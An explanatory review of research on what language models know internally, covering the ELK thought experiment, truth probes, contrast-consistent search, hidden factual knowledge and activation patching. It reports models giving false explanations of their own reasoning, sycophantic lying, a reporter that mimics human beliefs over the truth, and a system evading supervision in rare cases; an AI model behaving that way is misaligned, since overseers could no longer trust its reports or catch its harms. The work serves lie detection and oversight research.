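# What language models know: evidence from their internals, and heuristic arguments for estimating their behaviour and beliefs

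## Why a model's answers do not settle what it knows

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its answers need not match what the network has worked out internally. A model may repeat a common misconception because people often write it, or justify a choice with a reason that did not influence it. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model represents and can use but does not necessarily state when asked. Finding it requires looking inside the network. Some researchers try to read particular facts from the numbers that a network computes. Others, led by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), try to turn an explanation of how a network works into numerical estimates of what it will do, and hope eventually to use such explanations to tell what the model believes.

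### The diamond in the vault

Both lines of research go back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building holds a diamond, and its security machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system's core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

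Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but in others a robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, and the predicted footage looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues argued that the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. They did not consider extra cameras a sufficient remedy, because the owners would be using them to guard against their own security system, and a capable enough planner might fool those cameras too.

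The owners could instead ask the predictor about the room by adding a second output, a "reporter", that shares its internal computation and answers questions. They can train the reporter only on scenarios simple enough for people to know the right answer, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those. The first, the direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The second, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. Only the translator is useful when the footage is misleading, but this training does not favour it. The two reporters give the same answers where people are right, and where people make mistakes, training favours the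 simulator because it copies them.

This worst-case argument shows that training *could* produce the simulator, but not how often it would. It assumes a predictor that reasons by inference over a graph of linked variables, and Christiano and colleagues accepted that real networks will be messier than this. Researchers have the same worry about language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work on detecting lies, and its *Interpretability* agenda still lists as an open question whether researchers who think they have found a model's belief have instead found the model's estimate of what the user believes.

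### What a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms the vector at each position. The vectors at each layer are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which determine what each layer does to its input, stay fixed after training.

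Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in". Any information about New Orleans that the network uses to predict the next token has to reach the last position of the last layer, because the network computes the prediction from that activation alone. It computes a logit, a score that can be positive or negative, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

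Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next token in existing text more probable, and fine-tuning then favours answers that people rate highly. Neither phase aims at truth as such. People often say false things, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein think that sceptics who conclude from this that a text predictor cannot know anything confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains. A network might do so too because it helps with prediction.

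### Why a next-token probability is not a degree of belief

A probability of 0.9 on the token "Yes" does not necessarily mean that a model is 90% confident. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street looked for a rule that would justify this reading, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?". The simplest rule equates the model's credence, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with the probability of "Yes", but this ignores other affirmative answers such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens includes those answers, but the totals for yes and no still sum to less than one because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing each total by their sum corrects this, but it leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which are also good answers. If "Yes" has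 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. Each rule can also give a different result when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?".

The probabilities also depend on a setting outside the model. Given logits x, the probability of token k is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that the user picks. Take a model with only two possible tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 0. "Yes" gets 88% at a temperature of 1, 73% at 2 and 98% at 0.5, with nothing inside the model having changed. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, normally 1, is a principled choice. That removes the distortion and still supplies no reason to think that what remains is a credence.

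The simplest rule has the advantage of being completely general, since one can put any proposition into the question. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes this and calls the rule "minimal assent". The paper also says that for something to count as a credence, stronger beliefs must be harder to give up in the face of new evidence. The definition of a token probability does not guarantee that.

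Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that developers want a model's output probabilities to serve two incompatible purposes. A model of text should give a popular myth a probability that matches how often people write it, while a model that answers questions should give it almost none. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write its probability in the answer. The evidence for that remedy is mixed at best. Keeling and Street judge reported confidence unreliable, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, got poor results when they asked models for written scores on factual questions, though they tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

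### What questions and samples can establish

Asking a model a direct question shows what it will say, which is often correct on settled facts, but is much weaker evidence of why it said it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The prompts asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein almost always appears. Hao and colleagues then planted a thought in the working, written as if it were the model's own. In the hostile version, the model had to avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. In the mild version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing from its list.

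| Model | Kept the item, hostile reason | Disclosed the reason, hostile | Kept the item, mild reason | Disclosed the reason, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted thought, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time across 50 such prompts, so the planted reason caused the omissions. But most of the models' explanations gave a different reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention.

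Giving another reason is not quite the same as denying the real one, and an answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. Hao and colleagues also say in one place that the follow-up question was asked only about lists that had dropped the item, and in another that it was asked about all 30,000. If the second is right, some of DeepSeek-R1's non-disclosures come from lists that still included Einstein. This cannot explain the Qwen results, where few lists kept the item. Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reason four times as often as the hostile one, which suggests that disclosure depends heavily on what the reason is.

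Repeated sampling counts a model's answers instead of asking it for an explanation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and had a second model reduce each one to its meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They defined the model's confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

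Their explanation is that if a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer, and pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. For this to work, the network must have information about how its answers will be distributed before it writes a word. So calibration is some evidence of internal information about uncertainty. But that information is about the model's own likely answers, and the model can have it without representing which answer is correct.

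Calibration also broke down after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and when models reasoned step by step, which covers much of how people use them. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, criticises earlier evidence for covering only short answers that need a single step. Checking calibration also requires an answer key, which the owners of the vault don't have for the cases that matter.

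Sampling a model's answers can completely miss a fact it knows. Gekhman and colleagues pair correct answers to a question with plausible wrong ones, and define how well a model knows the fact as the fraction of pairs in which a score taken from the model ranks the correct answer higher. External scores use only output probabilities, while internal scores use activations. Their internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. On about 1,700 questions, the probe beat every external score for all three models. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though 1,000 samples had never produced it.

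One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct "Volvo Buses" practically zero. When Gemma was asked whether a proposed answer was true, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.98. The probe ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which does not indicate confidence that the answer was correct. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the external scores involved no such training, so part of the 40% may reflect the training.

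### What would count as a belief

Ranking answers correctly is a modest standard, because the model need not do anything with the ranking. Herrmann and Levinstein set four stricter criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the representation is mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can therefore test accuracy only on settled questions, not on claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely believed by Westerners.

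Coherence means that the readings fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a high reading for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for its negation. We can check this without knowing which statements are true. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. However, readings that track what most Westerners believe can also pass this test.

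Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is pragmatic. A model might track truth with a different code for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs. But nobody could then trust a method that works on cities when applying it to a question with no known answer, which is the purpose of developing the method.

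The last criterion is whether the model uses the representation. Suppose researchers tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it picks the umbrella. If they then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it picks the newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation. The test is difficult because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, so the same belief could produce quite different outputs.

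Many philosophers would say that belief needs no such inner label. Donald Davidson in the 1970s and Daniel Dennett in the 1980s attributed beliefs from behaviour. On this view, someone believes that it will rain if that belief, together with their desires, makes the best sense of what they do. Decision theorists infer a person's credences from the bets they prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein do not reject this approach for humans, but they argue that it suits language models poorly, because a model cannot collect on a bet and its behaviour is mostly text. They add that anyone who holds the weights can inspect and alter every activation. Their point about behaviour has weakened since 2024, as models have begun to act over long tasks, but their point about access to activations has not. In the vault example, the behavioural evidence is the predicted footage, which looks equally good whether or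 not the diamond is there.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies to neural networks a question from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. The evidence extends beyond a network's inputs and outputs to its weights, activations and history, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers wants to use this evidence to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing a complete claim or having it as a goal. Finding concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the claim is not enough either, because it matters a great deal whether the model believes a war has happened or is aiming for one.

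Chalmers's test for the field is "thought logging", a system that would list a model's important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Active judgements like this one would be found in the activations, and standing beliefs in the weights. Chalmers also offers a weaker notion of attitudes, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, for those who object that a machine without a mind cannot believe anything. No existing method comes close to producing a full log, and he expects the work to take decades.

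Two questions remain. The first is which internal state, if any, carries the knowledge. Chalmers notes that theories of mental content mostly appeal to what a state correlates with and what it causes. Experimenters study the former by reading activations and the latter by changing them. The second question is whether an explanation of a network's mechanism can predict behaviour that nobody has observed. This matters in practice because, according to AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* agenda, a system that intends to evade supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will fail, which ordinary testing would almost never encounter. ARC proposes using heuristic arguments, which support a numerical estimate without proving it. In the vault example, an explanation of how the predictor normally comes to show a diamond should make footage produced in some other way stand out,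 even when it looks the same on screen.

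## What probes trained on activations show

Probes are the simplest tool for reading knowledge from activations. Some accurately classify statements as true or false on topics absent from their training data, but researchers disagree about what these probes detect.

### How to build a probe

A researcher first collects statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researcher then runs each one through the model and saves the activation from one layer, usually at the last token, because attention can gather information from the whole sentence there. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

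A linear probe has one weight for each of these numbers. It subtracts the average activation μ from the new activation h, multiplies each resulting number by its weight, and adds up the products. A final function σ turns this score into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The list of weights w also describes a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers with a working probe often say they have found a "truth direction".

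Logistic regression, the usual way to choose w, adjusts the weights until the probe gives true training statements probabilities near 1 and false ones probabilities near 0. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) is 0.5 above the overall average on the first number, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

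The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of training and on statements about a different topic, which is the more revealing test. Many papers report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true from false but scores the false statements higher.

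### The search for a truth direction

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early classifiers of this kind to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on statements containing "not". The classifiers had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for something more general. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, added negated versions of some, and trained probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

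In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons could classify Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Probes trained on city statements did better on other datasets if the training data also included negations. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that a probe trained only on plain statements can rely on association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a feature that tracks association will be just as high for "Beijing is not in China", which is false, as for "Beijing is in China". When the training data includes both kinds of statement, association no longer separates true from false, so the probe has to rely on a different feature.

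Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were detecting how probable a text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability cannot explain the success of the truth probes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, using only uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

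### How far truth probes transfer

Later work has tested these probes on more models and harder statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the failures on negation came more from the models than from the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using Llama models of increasing ability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) summarises their results as strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to harder question-answering benchmarks. However, Bao and colleagues set a low threshold for success on negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer.

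Poulis and colleagues found that how a probe handles negation also depends on its layer. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Early layers seem to represent something like association, which goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. A signal that tracks truth in both becomes dominant only later. So two researchers can disagree about negation because they probed different layers.

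Probes transferred much less well when checking a statement took several steps. A probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims about five, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation worked well on city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, but much less well on sums with two or three operations.

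Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts. But these models have only 2 to 9 billion weights, and they may often not have computed the answer by the last token, leaving no signal for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues argue against this explanation for the five-city lists, since a probe trained on them does find a signal. However, that probe's score of 0.82 is well short of perfect, and they did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

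They also found that a small change of prompt can alter the direction. Probes trained on simple factual statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" were almost at right angles to those trained on the statements alone. Such an instruction sometimes helped, making arithmetic probes transfer better to statements about cities. Still, anyone using a probe has to choose a layer and a prompt, and the right choice is not obvious without labelled test cases.

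Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They then tested probes on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, asked it again for a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a *true* statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. Probes trained on the five types performed close to chance on both kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

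A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. That seems right, but it is less clear that the general direction represents truth. The labels in the dishonest-person data count true statements as lies, so a probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary facts cannot be detecting literal truth. It may be detecting something closer to whether the speaker is misleading the listener, which would be useful for catching lies but not for finding out where the diamond is.

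The joint probe also needed labelled examples of sycophancy to detect it, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new types of deception. Fine-tuning makes detection harder. Probes trained on four of the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama models that had only been pre-trained, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-weight chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-weight one.

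### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes depend on labels, and people can label only what they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a probe without labels, using the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, whatever the facts are. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a model to satisfy this constraint, so a probe that does might be detecting what the model knows.

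Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from unlabelled yes-no questions. Each question yields a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two activations differ in an obvious way, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

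consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

If a probe outputs p⁺ = 0.9 for a statement and p⁻ = 0.2 for its negation, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence term is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a loss of 0 by always outputting 0.5, which is consistent but uninformative. The confidence term raises that probe's loss to 0.25. The final score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here, and anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

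The loss is zero for outputs of 1 and 0 and also for outputs of 0 and 1, so it can't be used to determine which end of the direction is "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

They tested CCS on ten datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with a supervised probe and with the model's own choice between the two answers, corrected for any general bias towards one of them. The table gives average accuracy across five of their six models. They excluded the sixth, T0, because its training had included most of the datasets.

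| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS trained its probe without labels and still beat the models' answers by four points on average. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points. The supervised probe did far better everywhere, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

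In the test closest to the purpose of CCS, Burns and colleagues started prompts with wrongly answered questions to try to make the model keep answering wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed high, at 83.8%. We would expect this if CCS were detecting knowledge that the outputs failed to express. But the prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

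### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 as well. This probe reaches the lowest possible loss while "answering" every question according to its number of letters. (A real probe can only approach zero, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1.)

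They also corrected a slight bias in the loss and proved that any CCS probe can then be converted into one for an arbitrary property without changing the corrected loss. The theorems show that if CCS does find knowledge, something other than its loss must be responsible, such as the dataset, the prompt or the way the model arranges its activations. Neither theorem shows that training will find a probe for an arbitrary property, or that such a probe could be linear.

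To test what training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, as Burns and colleagues had done. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy, and which probes did so depended only on their random starting values. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same extra word, so these probes must have been using the combination of that word and the proposed answer, a feature few researchers would think to rule out.

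A less artificial version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, randomly chosen to be positive or negative about the review. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The probe might have found Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

In another experiment, the model had to classify texts by topic after reading examples in which Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the new text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and on other topics they performed well. Two standard methods that ignore consistency mostly gave the correct topic: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data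 vary most, and a clustering method.

Even without a planted distraction, the prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. The instruction may make truth more prominent in the activations, but a user without an answer key cannot tell which prompt gives more accurate results.

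Results from PCA also cast doubt on whether the consistency requirement contributes much. Scott Emmons had calculated from Burns and colleagues' results that a PCA version was about 97–98% as effective as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that the contrast pairs, rather than the loss, supply most of the useful signal. Marks and Tegmark found results that fit this explanation. When they trained CCS on simple statements paired with their opposites, in datasets where little besides truth varied, it transferred about as well as supervised probes in the larger models.

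Defenders of the general approach have two replies. The first is to require more than consistency under negation, for example that probabilities also behave properly when statements are joined with "and". Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove crude distractions such as Banana, but not the beliefs of people whom the model can simulate, since most of those beliefs are consistent too. The second reply, which Burns made in 2022, is that a model will contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

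*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* leaves open how often a real dataset contains a distraction as prominent as the planted ones, but its core criticism does not depend on that. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a fix, acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be the desired knowledge. The loss can still be low when this happens, so the user cannot detect the problem from a low loss.

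### Hidden factual knowledge

A probe can also classify single statements well when the model doesn't know the relevant facts. For instance, it might detect the model's uncertainty, and a model can be unsure of an answer without knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore rank several answers to the same question. They define K as the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher.

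The question about the Volvo B58 had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them puts the correct answer ahead in three pairs, so K is 3/8. Ranking them by the probability that the model calls each one true gives 5/8, because ties don't count. Ranking them by the probe's score gives 8/8.

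By this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than *every* external score, by a clear margin. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, subjects they chose because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they collected about 1,000 sampled answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a language model judge which were correct. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, because those were the only ones where they could be fairly confident that the activations held the answer.

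The probe scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and subject. The average gap of 40% is relative, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. Among the external scores, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true always worked best. It worked especially well in Llama, which is why Llama's gap was smaller. Showing Llama the right answer and asking whether it was true therefore revealed much of the knowledge it failed to express when it wrote an answer.

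Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% for the model's default answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. This is good evidence that the activations contain facts that the model rarely or never writes. It is less certain that this knowledge is hidden in the strict sense, because the definition covers every possible external score and the main comparison used only three. A classifier trained on output probabilities might close some of the gap with the probe.

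### What a correlation can establish

A probe that works on new statements shows that the information is decodable, meaning that someone with the activations and the right weights can recover it. This rules out the view that a model holds nothing about a fact beyond what it says, but it does not show that the model uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, the Banana probes recovered the added word perfectly, but that is no reason to think Chinchilla judges films by whether the prompt mentions a banana. Testing whether a model relies on a direction requires changing the activation, as in the umbrella example.

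Decoding also doesn't show which property the probe has found. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if the true and the expected answer agree on every training example, we cannot tell from the labels which of the two the probe reads. Testing the probe on common misconceptions helps a little, because the truth then differs from popular opinion. But experts have usually corrected those misconceptions in print, so a probe that passes this test might be reading expert opinion.

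This is the human simulator problem again, with a probe in place of the reporter. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is not yet a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. One way around this is to teach the model specific knowledge during training, which gives the experimenter independent grounds for saying what it knows.

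## What intervening on a model's internals shows

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. This gives stronger evidence than probing about what causes an answer, but the results are easy to overinterpret, particularly as evidence of where in the network the model stores a piece of knowledge.

### Activation patching

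The standard technique, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first (clean) prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second (corrupted) prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation carried information that determines which city the model names.

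A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch. Then

recovery = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where copying an activation restores the answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components tested, so researchers often quickly estimate each component's effect first and patch only the promising ones. A related technique, ablation, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero.

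Copying and removing can give different results. Suppose two parts of a network can each supply the answer "Paris" alone. Copying either one into the corrupted run restores the answer, but removing either one from the clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies it. Someone who only tried removal would conclude that neither part mattered.

A location on the map can show full recovery even if the model doesn't work out the city there. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying the input vectors for "Eiffel Tower" gives 100% recovery, since the prompts differ in nothing else, but those vectors only identify the words. Copying the final activation at the last token also gives 100% recovery because it determines the prediction, but this activation only holds the finished answer. Patching follows the difference between the two prompts through the network, and it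 is hard to say where the model gets from the building's name to the city's.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a few neighbouring layers, rather than copying activations, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

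Their account of how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" has three stages. First, the small neural networks in the early layers enrich the activation at "Tower", the last token of the subject, with many attributes associated with the building, which might include Paris, France and iron. Then information about the relation, in this case location, passes to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention at that position extracts the matching attribute from the activation at "Tower", and "Paris" becomes the likely next token.

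The evidence for the order comes from the blocking experiments, in which cutting off the words that express the relation did the most damage in earlier layers and cutting off the subject did the most damage in later ones. Enrichment at "Tower" cannot depend on the question that follows, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a similar example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up "basketball" but also "Chicago", which this sentence doesn't need.

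So a model can have "Paris" in its activations even when it is not about to output it. The account also makes it harder to name one place where the fact is stored. Each attention layer contains units called attention heads, which work in parallel. Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract the answer often encode associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights. The fact may therefore be stored partly in those weights and partly in the weights that enrich the subject.

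### Editing a fact

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had given a simpler picture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a version of patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject to obscure what the sentence was about, then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token did a lot to recover the answer, and the small neural networks in those layers seemed to be responsible. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks act as a memory for facts.

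They tested this by editing the memory. The second weight matrix W in one of these networks receives a vector k, which identifies the subject, and returns Wk, which carries the subject's attributes. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they searched for an output v that would make the model answer "Rome", and changed the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For any other subject, with vector m, the output changes by (v − Wk) times the number uᵀm, so u was chosen to keep that number small for typical inputs. The edit is called rank-one because the matrix added to W is a single column multiplied by a single row. Edited models gave the new answer even when the prompt was reworded, which looked like good evidence that tracing had found where the model stored the fact.

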